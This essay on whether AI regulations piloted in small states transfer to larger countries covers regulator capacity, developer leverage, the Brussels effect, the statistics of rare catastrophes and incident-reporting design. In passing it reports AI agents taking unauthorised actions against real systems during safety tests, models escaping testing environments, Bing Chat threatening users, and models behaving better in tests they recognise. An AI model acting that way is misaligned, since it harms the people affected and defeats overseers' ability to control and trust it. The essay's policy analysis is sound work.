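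Deasey-Weinstein argues that a separate AI regulator would be illogical at the islands' scale. The plan is to give AI duties to bodies that already work. The financial services regulator is used to risk-based rules, and the Ombudsman's office already deals with cross-border compliance. The islands have also put education ahead of regulation. Deasey-Weinstein has sought advice from officials and experts in Malta, Singapore, the Isle of Man and Britain.

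Larger places also use existing bodies to oversee AI. Two thirds of the European jurisdictions in Cabas Arráiz's database spread AI oversight across existing authorities, and Finland gave part of the job to its energy and medicines regulators. Four in five of the bodies in the mapping of middle powers had mandates older than general-purpose AI. The drawback, as Schwab and colleagues point out, is that duties fall only where the old regime already applied. A financial regulator can question a bank about its credit model, but it has no obvious reason to inspect a school that marks essays with a chatbot.

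Deasey-Weinstein also makes the usual case for small test sites, arguing that in Cayman every relevant decision-maker fits in one room and a pilot can go from idea to revision within months. This is an official's account of a plan, with no results yet, so it can't show that the arrangement protects anyone. Brazil couldn't get all its decision-makers into one room, but if the arrangement works, the lesson for large countries may be to start with whichever regulator already inspects the right firms.

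### Expertise that small states lack

Large states have an advantage in some tasks. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test frontier models, and by 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, or roughly £1 per British resident. An institute of the same size would cost Estonia about £48 per resident, and the country might still struggle to find 100 suitable people. Singapore's university-based institute has operated on a small fraction of the British budget.

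The difference matters because testing an advanced model requires people who can notice what it is doing. In July 2026 the British institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during its tests. Schwab and colleagues report that it recorded 19 such events across ten test runs. These were failures in the institute's own tests, but a ministry with two generalists assigned to AI would have had little chance of running tests this demanding, and even less of working out what went wrong.

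Small countries can borrow some of this expertise. The institute gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, and it has tested models jointly with Singapore. Borrowing works less well in an emergency, when a government needs its own staff to interpret a result the same day.

An agency can have technical expertise without legal authority. The British institute can't compel a company to hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary access. The EU's evaluation unit has legal powers, but its staff of 36 is far smaller than the institute's. A government that wants both Britain's testing and Europe's powers has no complete example to copy.

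### Capacity for the task

In this evidence, population predicted how soon EU members named their authorities, but it was a poor predictor of how they did on harder tasks. Spain, with 49 million people, opened its sandbox before any of the small states. It had created a specialised agency two years earlier, though in June 2026 it still hadn't formally named one of its two authorities.

The general quality of a country's administration isn't enough to predict whether a rule will work. Denmark is well administered, yet it left new rules without a supervisor. In New York, the congestion charge reduced traffic, while a law on hiring software introduced a year and a half earlier had almost no visible effect. The state transport authority that runs the charge has cameras that record every car entering the zone. The city department enforcing the hiring law had no comparable way to find out which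 employers were using software to reject applicants.

Explaining these results by capacity for the specific task risks circularity. If a regulator's success proves it had the capacity and its failure proves it didn't, no result could disprove the theory. The theory predicts something only if an observer could have judged the capacity in advance. In 2023, anyone could have checked that Spain had a specialised agency and that New York's enforcers would depend on complaints from people who didn't know they had grounds to complain. But these are only two cases, picked with hindsight, and Denmark's trouble came from an election, which no measure of staff or skill would have captured. The evidence therefore favours task-specific capacity over population as a predictor, but it doesn't show how much better it is.

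Administrative capacity changes which countries look similar. Suppose a state of five million people successfully pilots a rule that hospitals must report errors by diagnostic software, using an experienced medical device inspectorate. A country of 80 million with a similar inspectorate, staffed in proportion, may be a better candidate for the rule than a neighbour of four million that would give the job to a new AI office with three lawyers. For a rule about testing frontier models, the smaller country could be the better candidate if its new office had hired engineers and the larger country's inspectorate had none.

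## How frontier AI differs from what has been piloted

A country can hire engineers to test frontier models and still have little power over the companies that build them. A hospital that uses AI can't move abroad to avoid a rule, but the leading developers are already based mostly in the United States and China. Almost every other government therefore has to deal with companies that, as Schwab and colleagues put it, "it cannot license or tax".

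Frontier AI differs in four ways from what small countries have piloted so far. Its developers are foreign, the harms people fear most from it are rare, its models change within months, and a rule that changes a model may change it everywhere at once.

### Willing companies

Suppose a small country asks developers to let its AI institute test each new model for two weeks before release. Three companies agree and follow through, so the pilot's report records full compliance. But they may have agreed because the testing took only a few engineers' time and won them some goodwill. The country won't learn whether the rule binds them until the institute finds something alarming and asks a company to postpone a release. If that never happens, the pilot will have tested only whether companies cooperate when little is asked of them. A large country that copied the rule to stop dangerous releases would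 be relying on companies to postpone them when asked, which the pilot never tested.

What a company will put up with depends partly on how much the country is worth to it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. If a small country accounts for 0.5% of that, its market is worth

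$17 billion × 0.005 = $85 million a quarter.

The 0.5% is an assumption, but not a low one. Anthropic reported in its Economic Index of September 2025 that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as would be expected from the country's population. Singapore has slightly under 0.1% of the world's working-age people, so its share of Claude use would be around 0.4%. Most small countries would have far less.

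The company has a financial reason to leave once a rule costs it more than the profit it makes in the country. At Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 15%, quarterly revenue of $85 million yields a profit of about $13 million. The company would probably lose more than that by leaving, because the margin also reflects costs it would still have to pay, such as training new models. The highest cost it would accept is therefore between $13 million and $85 million a quarter.

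That is plenty to pay for a few people who file incident reports, but much too little to make the company change its plans for the rest of the world. If holding back a new model for a month cost 5% of that month's worldwide revenue, the company would lose about $283 million, more than three times what it earns in the small country in a quarter. Holding the model back only in that country would cost about $1.4 million, so the company would do that instead. The rule would then delay the model for the country's residents, but would not protect them from an agent running abroad that breaks into computers across borders.

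Developers keep some models out of some countries. In June 2026 OpenAI confined the limited release of a new model to the United States (*OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*, Digital Journal, 2026). Any rules other governments wrote about how their hospitals used the model would have had no effect, because those hospitals didn't have it. Even very large markets sometimes have to wait. A study described in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Euronews, 2026) found that 11% of advanced model releases reached Europe later than the United States or not at all, and attributed this to data protection rules.

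A developer's response to a rule depends on more than the cost of complying. It might obey an expensive rule in Singapore because a public quarrel with a respected government would worry customers elsewhere. It might also fight a cheap rule for fear that larger countries would copy it. In both cases the company is responding to how people or governments in other countries might react, so its behaviour in the pilot is a poor guide to what it would do once a large country had made the rule law.

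### The Brussels effect

Rules set in a large market can sometimes govern how companies behave far beyond its borders. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) gave a name to the European Union's ability to spread its standards without treaties or other countries' cooperation. Companies must meet European rules to sell in Europe, and following those rules everywhere is often cheaper than running two versions of the business.

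In an interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, set out five conditions for this to happen:

1. The jurisdiction has a consumer market too large for companies to give up.
2. It has the institutions and expertise to regulate.
3. It has the political will to make strict rules.
4. The rules apply to something that can't easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can leave.
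5. Companies can't divide their production, or don't find it worthwhile, so they follow one standard in all markets.

Bradford thought only the EU met all five conditions. Singapore has the institutions but not a large enough market, and so far has mostly chosen guidance over strict rules.

The fifth condition, that production is indivisible, is in doubt for AI. Production can be indivisible for legal reasons (two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another), for technical reasons, or because separate versions cost too much. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about which of these applies to AI models. On one view, AI rules are easier to divide than Europe's data protection law was. That law forced companies to rebuild the systems that stored and processed data, and they had little reason to keep a weaker set for other countries. With AI, the expensive part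 is the model, which can stay the same everywhere while the company writes thorough risk assessments for Europe and brief ones for other countries. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so a company that signs the code would have to pay for a separate model in each market to avoid applying them worldwide.

Both views are plausible because they concern different rules. A duty to publish a summary of test results is easy to confine to one region. It is harder to confine a duty to train a model to refuse to help make biological weapons, because retraining is costly and few companies would want to advertise a less careful version. The rules that matter most for catastrophic risks are therefore more likely to spread, provided that a government with a large enough market to insist on them adopts them first.

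*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that a market's absolute size and its relative size affect companies differently. A company gives up more profit by leaving a market that is larger in absolute terms, and it is more likely to sell the compliant product elsewhere when the market is larger relative to the rest of the world. A small country's market is small by both measures, even if the country is rich.

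*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act may cover some models that developers never release to the public. A small country could quickly copy that provision into its own law, but developers would take it less seriously because they have less to lose there.

Bradford also distinguishes companies' voluntary use of European standards from foreign governments' adoption of European-style laws. The first can lead to the second, since firms that already follow the strict rules may lobby their own governments to impose them on competitors. A small state's rule can spread through its reputation, but businesses will seldom lobby their governments to adopt it.

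### Ten quiet years

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations in September that the risks of AI included losing control of autonomous systems and the use of AI to build biological weapons (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A government that pilots a rule against such catastrophes will most likely see none during the pilot, whether or not the rule works.

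Suppose a country applies a rule for ten years and no catastrophe occurs. If the risk in each year is p, the chance of ten quiet years in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. To find the largest risk that is still compatible with this record at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten years without harm are therefore compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 26%. The actual risk may be far lower, but this record alone can't rule out a risk that hardly anybody would accept. If the risk were 5% a year, a country would still get through ten years unharmed about 60% of the time. Bringing the upper limit down to 1% would take roughly 300 years without harm.

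The record is even less useful for judging the rule. Suppose one group of experts thinks the rule halves the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, and another thinks it does nothing. Ten quiet years in a row have a 90% chance if the first group is right and an 82% chance if the second is. Someone who was 50% confident that the rule works should therefore become about 52% confident after seeing them.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every year and that one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a technology that changes so fast. If only the models of the last three years were capable of causing a catastrophe, only three of the ten years are informative, and the upper limit rises to 63%. A limit on last year's risk also doesn't apply to next year's models.

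Adding more countries helps less than it seems to, because they all use the same few models. If each country's risk were independent, twenty countries with ten incident-free years each would provide 200 country-years of evidence, which would lower the upper limit on the annual risk to about 1.5%. But a model that escaped its developer's control would probably endanger all twenty at once, so their combined records are closer to ten years of evidence than to 200.

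### Models that change before a pilot reports

Singapore's AI Agents Sandbox took nine months from opening to published results, and in that time Google released a new generation of its Gemini models. Many policy pilots take longer, and China's lasted a little over two years on average. If developers release a new generation every six months, a law that took two years to pilot and another year to draft would apply to models six generations newer than those the pilot began with.

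Prices change too. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Cheaper models attract more use, which may cause more incidents, and a ministry halfway through a pilot could mistake the increase for a failure of its rule.

The set of companies that a rule covers can change. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and a 2025 California law sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. As developers use more computing power, more models cross any fixed threshold. A rule might cover three large companies during the pilot, all with lawyers and safety teams, and twenty companies by the time another country enacts it.

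Pilots can still produce findings that outlast the model tested. Error rates and lists of weaknesses go out of date with the model, but findings about how well officials read test reports, or how a company answers their questions, stay accurate for longer. Frequent releases help, because each one is another chance to try the testing procedure. An institute that tests five models in two years can see whether it finds faults sooner with practice. It should publish such findings separately from its verdict on each model, so that other governments know which ones still apply to newer models.

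### No country left for comparison

Researchers can't measure a rule's effect by comparing places with and without it if the rule changes the product everywhere. Suppose an AI agent leaks personal data in ten of every million tasks. Europe then requires the agent to ask for confirmation before it fills in a form. The developer finds it easier to add this step worldwide, and leaks fall to four per million. A researcher who compared Europe with Brazil would find the same leak rate in both and might conclude that the rule had no effect.

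One government can affect users in every country almost overnight. In June 2026, Anthropic took its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the Trump administration told it to prevent foreign nationals from using them (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The company said it couldn't reliably block only foreign nationals, so it disabled the models for everybody (Digital Journal). It also called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026). Access returned around 1 July, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls (Zafar, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026).

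Nobody designed this export control as an experiment, but it started and stopped on known dates, as Stockholm's congestion charge did in its trial. Known dates can make up for the lack of a comparison country without the rule. But Stockholm's trial lasted seven months, and the city could count cars every day. A gap of less than three weeks is far too short to learn anything about rare harms, and many users would have switched to another company's model.

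Researchers have two better options. They can compare the changed model with models from developers that made no change, if they adjust for other differences between the companies. Or the developer can show the new confirmation step to a randomly chosen half of its users for a month and count the leaks in each half. The second design would give a clear answer within one small country, but it needs the developer's help, and no responsible government would use it for a safeguard against biological weapons.

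Developers are unlikely to change a model worldwide because of one small country's rules. They are more likely to change the paperwork or the local settings, so neighbouring countries can usually still serve as a comparison. But that comparison can't show what would happen if the model itself had to change.

### What small states can control

Some countries have more influence over AI than the size of their markets would give them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. A government that controls an essential supply can impose conditions even on companies that sell little in its territory. Taiwan, with about 23 million people, and the Netherlands are both too large to count as small jurisdictions, but they are much smaller than the countries whose developers depend on them.

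That influence is harder to use than it looks. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, but it did so under pressure from Washington. It is much less clear that the government could block sales to chipmakers that serve American developers. Blocking sales is also a crude way to enforce a rule about, say, the quality of incident reports.

Data centres give some truly small states influence over AI. Ireland has just over five million people, and data centres use more than a fifth of its electricity. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019, and when it resumed in 2022 it required them to be energy efficient. A host country could likewise require operators to record who rents large numbers of chips. In Bradford's terms, a data centre is mobile until it is built and fixed afterwards. A host therefore has more power over existing data centres than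 over planned ones, but if it uses that power harshly, companies may build the next one elsewhere.

Lee reports a related argument from Tan Kiat How, the Singaporean minister who wants common ground on incident reporting. Tan compared AI with finance, saying that Singapore became a financial centre because companies from around the world could operate there with confidence, even though its domestic market was never the largest. A developer might accept strict rules in Singapore to keep doing business from there. If so, the $85 million understates Singapore's influence over the developer.

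All these forms of control are support factors, and a country that copies the rule may not have them. Suppose Singapore gets developers to disclose large training runs because they rent computing power there. Indonesia is many times larger, but the same rule might fail there if developers don't rent computing power in the country.

Countries can also pool their markets. This table uses Anthropic's quarterly revenue and its 15% adjusted margin, and the shares are assumptions:

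| Market | Share of revenue | Revenue a quarter | Operating profit a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small country | 0.5% | $85 million | $13 million |
| Twenty such countries together | 10% | $1.7 billion | $255 million |
| A bloc with a fifth of the market | 20% | $3.4 billion | $510 million |

If all twenty small countries refused to admit a model until the company had delayed it worldwide for a month, the delay would cost the company $283 million, slightly more than one quarter's profit from those countries. The company might well agree. Few countries could get such a delay alone. Even India, which ranked second to the United States, accounted for only 5.8% of consumer use of Claude during a week in November 2025, according to Anthropic's brief on the country.

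The threat works only if all twenty act together. Each would gain by letting the model in while the others still refused it, and the company could offer early access or a new office to the first government to do so. The EU avoids much of this problem by making one law for all its members. The countries that discussed Wong's incident-reporting pilot in October have no such arrangement, and Wong has asked only for voluntary reports. A successful pilot would show that they can share information, which is much easier than jointly refusing a popular product.

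### Warning signs

Governments can find out whether a rule helps without waiting for a catastrophe by counting a more common event that tends to precede one, which safety engineers call a leading indicator. Suppose an AI agent takes an unauthorised action in 5% of test runs, and a new safeguard is meant to halve that rate. Comparing about 900 runs with the safeguard to 900 without it would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An institute could do that in days, whereas counting catastrophes would take centuries.

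Tan's proposals rely on indicators of this kind. He wants countries to agree on which extra safeguards apply when an evaluation shows that a model has crossed an important capability threshold, for example in cyberattacks or biological research. Wong's interest in near misses follows the same logic. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the jurisdictions they mapped had a duty to report near misses.

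An indicator is useful only if improving it also reduces the harm. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The company had taken comfort from its falling rate of workplace injuries, but an independent panel later concluded that this rate was a poor measure of the danger of explosions. Slips and falls don't have the same causes as a tower overfilling with fuel. Similarly, a model that gives fewer rude answers is not necessarily less likely to escape its developer's control.

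Public counts of AI incidents are similarly hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to Schwab and colleagues. The 55% increase could mean that AI became more dangerous, more people used it, or journalists paid more attention.

To show that an indicator matters, researchers could check whether models that did worse on it later caused more real incidents of moderate severity, such as break-ins that did limited damage. These incidents are common enough to study. Researchers would have to repeat the check, because developers may train models to do well on the indicator without making them safer, and models may behave better in tests they recognise than in ordinary use. Extrapolating from moderate incidents to catastrophes will remain partly a matter of judgement. How much evidence is enough when the risk is urgent is a policy question.

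### Which measures should travel best

These differences affect testing methods, duties on users and powers over developers unequally. Testing methods should transfer best between countries. A country can test a model that is on sale without having power over its developer, testers can plant faults instead of waiting for disasters, and another country can repeat the test on the same model to see whether it gets the same result. But testing methods become outdated quickly, so a country that copies one should also copy the routine for replacing it.

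The next kind of rule places duties on organisations that use AI, such as hospitals and banks. These organisations stay in the country, and there are enough of them to compare those that have a duty with those that don't. Whether the duty works in another country depends mainly on that country's hospitals, banks and inspectors, much as the success of Kenya's contract teachers depended on who ran the programme. The result may carry over very well to a country with similar organisations but hardly at all to one without them.

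A small pilot provides the least evidence about powers over developers. It can show whether a form is clear or a secure channel works, but not whether a company would obey an order that cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, because a company would rather leave a small market than pay that much.

This order is a prediction, and nobody has yet measured how the effects of all three kinds of AI measure carry over. It could be wrong about frontier testing. A test for a dangerous capability may need access that the developer grants to only one or two governments, and people who can tell a real danger from a testing error. A method that works in Britain could therefore be useless in a country that downloads the same software. Duties on users might carry over better than expected if suppliers build them into the product. If a software company sells every hospital in the world a tool that logs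 its own errors, even countries with few inspectors will have the logs, though they will still need someone to read them.

The prediction could also fail for powers over developers, in a way that favours large countries. A small, well-run country may fail to control a developer only because its market is too small, so its failure is weak evidence that larger countries would fail too. If a developer ignored Estonia's order to fix a model, the EU as a whole might still succeed with the same order. If the developer then fixed the model for all its customers, people in countries that had never adopted the rule would benefit too.

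## What evidence should count before a country adopts a foreign AI rule

Small-country pilots provide the weakest evidence about powers over developers, yet a government would need those powers most if frontier models became dangerous. A cautious government could refuse to adopt any foreign rule until the evidence improves, or it could decide that waiting is riskier and act on the evidence it has. People who advise governments on AI disagree about which is more responsible.

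### The dispute over proof

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments that demand strong evidence will systematically neglect some risks. Researchers study what they can measure, and it is easier to catch a chatbot insulting an ethnic group than to detect its subtler prejudices. Companies also control much of what outsiders learn. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Even a run of good results can mislead people, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before its tenth launch ended in an explosion.

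Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because duties to register models, document risks and report incidents would produce the missing evidence. Without such duties, companies have a motive not to write dangers down, since an engineer's memo about a hazard may later help somebody sue them. Of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed, only the EU had a law requiring developers to report incidents in February 2025.

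The best argument for waiting is that some rules are hard to undo. A company that has moved its engineers abroad may not bring them back when parliament repeals the law, and a large firm that has paid for a compliance department may lobby to keep a rule that burdens its smaller rivals. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, being able to decide later has a value of its own. *Metis AI* (2026) calls this value by its technical name, quasi-option value. A government that adopts the rule at once gives up that value, and it will gain very little in return if the foreign result came from luck, eager volunteers or an unusually able regulator.

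Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote in 2024 that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before governments pursue "highly committal policy". The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to keep their existing rules until they understood what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems.

Both sides would ask for more evidence before adopting a rule that is expensive and hard to reverse, but they disagree, mainly about how many rules are like that. Casper and colleagues are probably right that registering a model costs a developer little, but they may expect too much from process rules. New York's law on hiring software was one such rule, and researchers found few published audits. Process rules produce evidence only if companies have to comply and someone competent reads what they submit.

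### Evidence before the harm

California, which has about 39 million people, has had to answer this question. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which was meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. Opponents had objected that the bill's penalties would make "AI business too risky in California", according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and Newsom wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". He then asked a group of academics how the state should govern such models.

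In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which neither endorses nor opposes any particular bill, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues reject the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. They point out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. They would also accept simulations, tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and comparisons with earlier industries. Tobacco companies, for example, suppressed research on their products, which is a reason to want independent studies of AI.

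The group also sorted risks by the strength of the evidence. Scams, bias and privacy violations have already done clear harm. The evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was still growing in 2025, and experts disagreed widely about it. For these risks, the group mostly recommended ways to learn more, including outside testing, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

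This broader definition of evidence is reasonable, since a government that waits for a catastrophe before acting will be too late to prevent it. But it also makes it easier to choose evidence to suit a conclusion. Someone who wants strict rules can cite tobacco, and someone who doesn't can cite a technology whose dangers people exaggerated. Bommasani and colleagues admit that no two cases are entirely parallel but offer no method for deciding how much a comparison should count.

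California then passed SB 53, a law meant to produce evidence. Developers of frontier models must publish how they manage risk and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents the law as a response to the dilemma that acting early may entrench policies that don't work, while delaying may leave people exposed. New York and Illinois have created similar frameworks. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

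Newsom has since supported stronger powers. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI systems, he ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Two months later, his government recommended mandatory independent testing, broader incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown, citing dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their testing environments (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

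Supporters of the 2024 bill can fairly say that the state lost two years, but nobody has shown that the bill would have prevented these incidents. It is also too early to tell how much the reports required by SB 53 contributed to Newsom's change of mind, because the first annual summary of them is not due until 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

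### A rule for deciding

A government can make this dispute more precise by asking how likely a measure has to be to work before adopting it makes sense. Let C be everything the measure costs, including officials' time, and B what it is worth if it has the same effect as in the pilot. If p is the chance that the effect transfers, adoption pays on average when

p × B > C, or p > C ÷ B

If a measure costs €10 million and would be worth €100 million if it worked, the threshold for adopting it is a 10% chance of success. A government could sensibly adopt it even if it expected it to fail. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues want governments to wait until a finding is at least 95% likely to be true. As a threshold for adoption, 95% would suit a measure that cost €95 million and would be worth €100 million if it worked.

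Officials can estimate p, the chance that a rule's effect will transfer, by multiplying the chance that the effect is real by the chance that a real effect would hold in their own country. A single success in a small trial may have only a 50% chance of being real. If officials think a real effect has a 60% chance of holding in their country, p is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.

The simple threshold assumes that a failed measure costs exactly C. In practice the loss could be smaller or larger. If L is the loss when the measure fails, the government gains B − C with chance p and loses L otherwise, so the threshold becomes

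p > L ÷ (B − C + L)

If the government can cancel a failing measure after a year, when it has spent only 4 of the 10, the threshold falls to about 4%. If failure would cost 50, perhaps because officials had already dismantled the safeguards the rule replaced, the threshold rises to about 36%.

A local trial might improve the decision. Suppose it costs 2 and gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the measure works. It also takes a year, and if the measure does work, that delay forfeits 10 of the benefit. With a 30% chance of transfer, the average results are:

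| Loss if the measure fails | Chance of transfer needed to adopt now | Average gain from adopting now | Average gain from a trial first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (easy to cancel) | 4% | 24 | 19 |
| 10 (the full cost) | 10% | 20 | 16 |
| 50 (hard to undo) | 36% | −8 | 10 |

For the measure that is hard to undo, adopting now has an average gain of 0.3 × 90 − 0.7 × 50 = −8. If the government runs the trial first, there is a 24% chance that the measure works and passes, and a 14% chance that it passes but doesn't work. The average gain is 0.24 × 80 − 0.14 × 50 − 2, or about 10. The trial is worth running unless the delay would lose more than about half of the benefit.

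For the measure that is easy to cancel, the trial is a waste of time and money because it can't change the decision. Even after a bad result, the chance of transfer would be almost 10%, still above the threshold. The government would spend less by adopting the measure and learning from the results. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper on regulating new technologies, makes a similar distinction between learning by doing, which risks irreversible harm, and learning by waiting, which delays the benefits. But a government can learn from a rule in force only if it measures the outcome, because otherwise it will not notice that the rule has failed and will never cancel it.

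Few officials could say whether p is 30% or 20%. When the evidence supports only a range of values, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) suggest checking whether an action is justified throughout that range. Their paper, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, concerns institutions that use AI to judge people, but the same test can be used here. If p could be anywhere from 15% to 60%, a government can adopt the measure with a 10% threshold but should not yet adopt the one with a 36% threshold.

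The decision rule works badly when B is enormous. If preventing a catastrophe is worth a million and a measure costs 10, the threshold is 0.001%, and almost any proposal passes, including proposals that contradict each other. Nobody can tell a 0.001% chance from a 0.0001% chance. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that estimating the probability that advanced AI will cause a disaster is meaningless without past data.

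Officials can limit the problem by comparing measures. An agency with twenty engineers can't run every scheme that passes, so it should weigh each one against the best other use of those engineers' time. Officials should also ask whether a measure could increase the danger, since a small chance of that can outweigh a small chance of success. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) recommend making society less vulnerable and keeping the ability to adapt, an approach that depends less on probabilities. For example, a hospital that can work without its AI for a day is safer whichever model fails and whatever the reason.

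### Eight questions about a foreign pilot

Officials can use the following questions to estimate how likely a foreign rule is to work in their country and the consequences of being wrong. The order matters because a careful study of local conditions is of little use if nobody knows whether the rule worked where it was first tried.

1. What outcome did the organisers measure? A count of tests or reports doesn't show that anyone was safer.
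2. What did they compare it with? If they compared only before and after, a better model or a quieter year could explain the improvement.
3. Who took part, and who chose them? Results from volunteers probably overstate the effect on everybody else. If the organisers published results by type of firm, officials can reweight them for their own country.
4. How did the measure produce its effect? The part that looks optional may be essential. In a Liberian school farming programme, pupils learned more only when the organisers also involved parents, according to IPA's *A Practical Guide to Designing Scalable Evaluations*, from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action.
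5. Which support factors did it need, and does this country have them?
6. Who would carry it out here? Officials should name the actual office and count its staff. IPA describes a Ghanaian tutoring scheme that got strong results with community volunteers, but the government struggled to sustain the cost of hiring them.
7. What could this country do to a company that refused to cooperate?
8. How would the government withdraw the measure if it failed? A law that lapses after three years unless parliament renews it is easier to abandon than a permanent one.

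A poor answer doesn't have to rule out a measure. If the organisers had no comparison group, for example, officials might lower p from 30% to 15% and still adopt the measure if it is cheap.

### A better incident-reporting pilot

The same questions can guide governments designing a pilot. Wong's proposed trial of AI incident reporting is still early enough to benefit from them. It might begin with hospitals that use AI to read scans or summarise records.

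The organisers first have to decide what to count. The number of reports is a poor measure of success because it depends heavily on who counts them. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents has recently averaged more than 300 a month, about as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Better measures are the share of serious incidents that reach the regulator and how long a fault takes to fix after it first appears.

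Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow definition of an incident, because past systems with broad definitions collected too many low-value reports. They also recommend requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. Requiring reports may not be enough, since compliance has been low even in some mandatory systems, such as those for adverse reactions to vaccines.

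The countries in a pilot should differ in the ways that matter to later adopters. A group of eight might include Singapore and Norway, but also Germany, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. If the scheme succeeds in all of them, a government outside the pilot has some reason to expect success too. If it fails only where inspectors are scarce, that government will know to check whether it has enough inspectors. A pilot in eight rich countries with excellent civil services would be easier to run, but couldn't provide either kind of evidence.

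Two countries could start the scheme every six months, in an order drawn by lot, and be compared with those still waiting. Eight countries are too few to rule out chance, so each should also draw lots to decide which of its hospitals start first. Waiting hospitals won't be filing reports, so auditors would need to check a random sample of records from both groups. But if a report from Norway leads a supplier to fix its software everywhere, the waiting hospitals benefit too, so the organisers should also trace each fault from the first report to the repair.

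The organisers can also test part of the mechanism by checking whether staff hide mistakes from a regulator that can punish them. Half of the hospitals, again chosen by lot, could report directly to the regulator. The other half could report to a neutral body that collects confidential safety reports, as the space agency NASA does for the American aviation regulator.

Ordinary health inspectorates should handle the reports with their usual staff and workload. If the work requires new people, IPA suggests choosing them at random from all candidates who would be acceptable in a full programme, instead of picking the best. The organisers should publish how long each report takes to process. At three hours a report, the 6,000 reports that a country of 100 million might receive in a year would keep about 11 people busy.

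They should also record every request to a supplier and every refusal. If suppliers fix faults within a month for Germany but take six months for Kenya, a small country will know that reports alone won't protect it.

Before the pilot starts, the participants should agree on what would count as failure, such as hospitals reporting fewer than one serious incident in ten. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about companies that adopt AI, warns that a staged decision preserves flexibility only if a meaningful decision remains for later. If ministers have already announced the permanent scheme, the pilot is only its first phase.

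### Counting the incidents nobody reported

To find out what share of incidents hospitals report, the organisers need to know how many there were, including those that nobody noticed. Two separate lists make an estimate possible. Suppose that in one country hospitals report 60 serious incidents in a year, auditors find 40, and 12 incidents are on both lists. The hospitals had reported 12 of the auditors' 40, or 30%. If they also reported 30% of all incidents, then

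total = 60 ÷ 0.30 = (60 × 40) ÷ 12 = 200

Together the two lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, which leaves about 112 that appear on neither. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

The estimate is rough because the overlap is only 12. A standard correction for small numbers, which Theodoro (2026) describes in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, lowers it to about 191 (95% confidence interval roughly 120 to 265). That is still much better than assuming only 88. The gap can be just as large in older reporting systems. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) cites studies that found that about two thirds of road-crash injuries in Queensland had no matching police record, and that French police counts had to be multiplied by 3.4.

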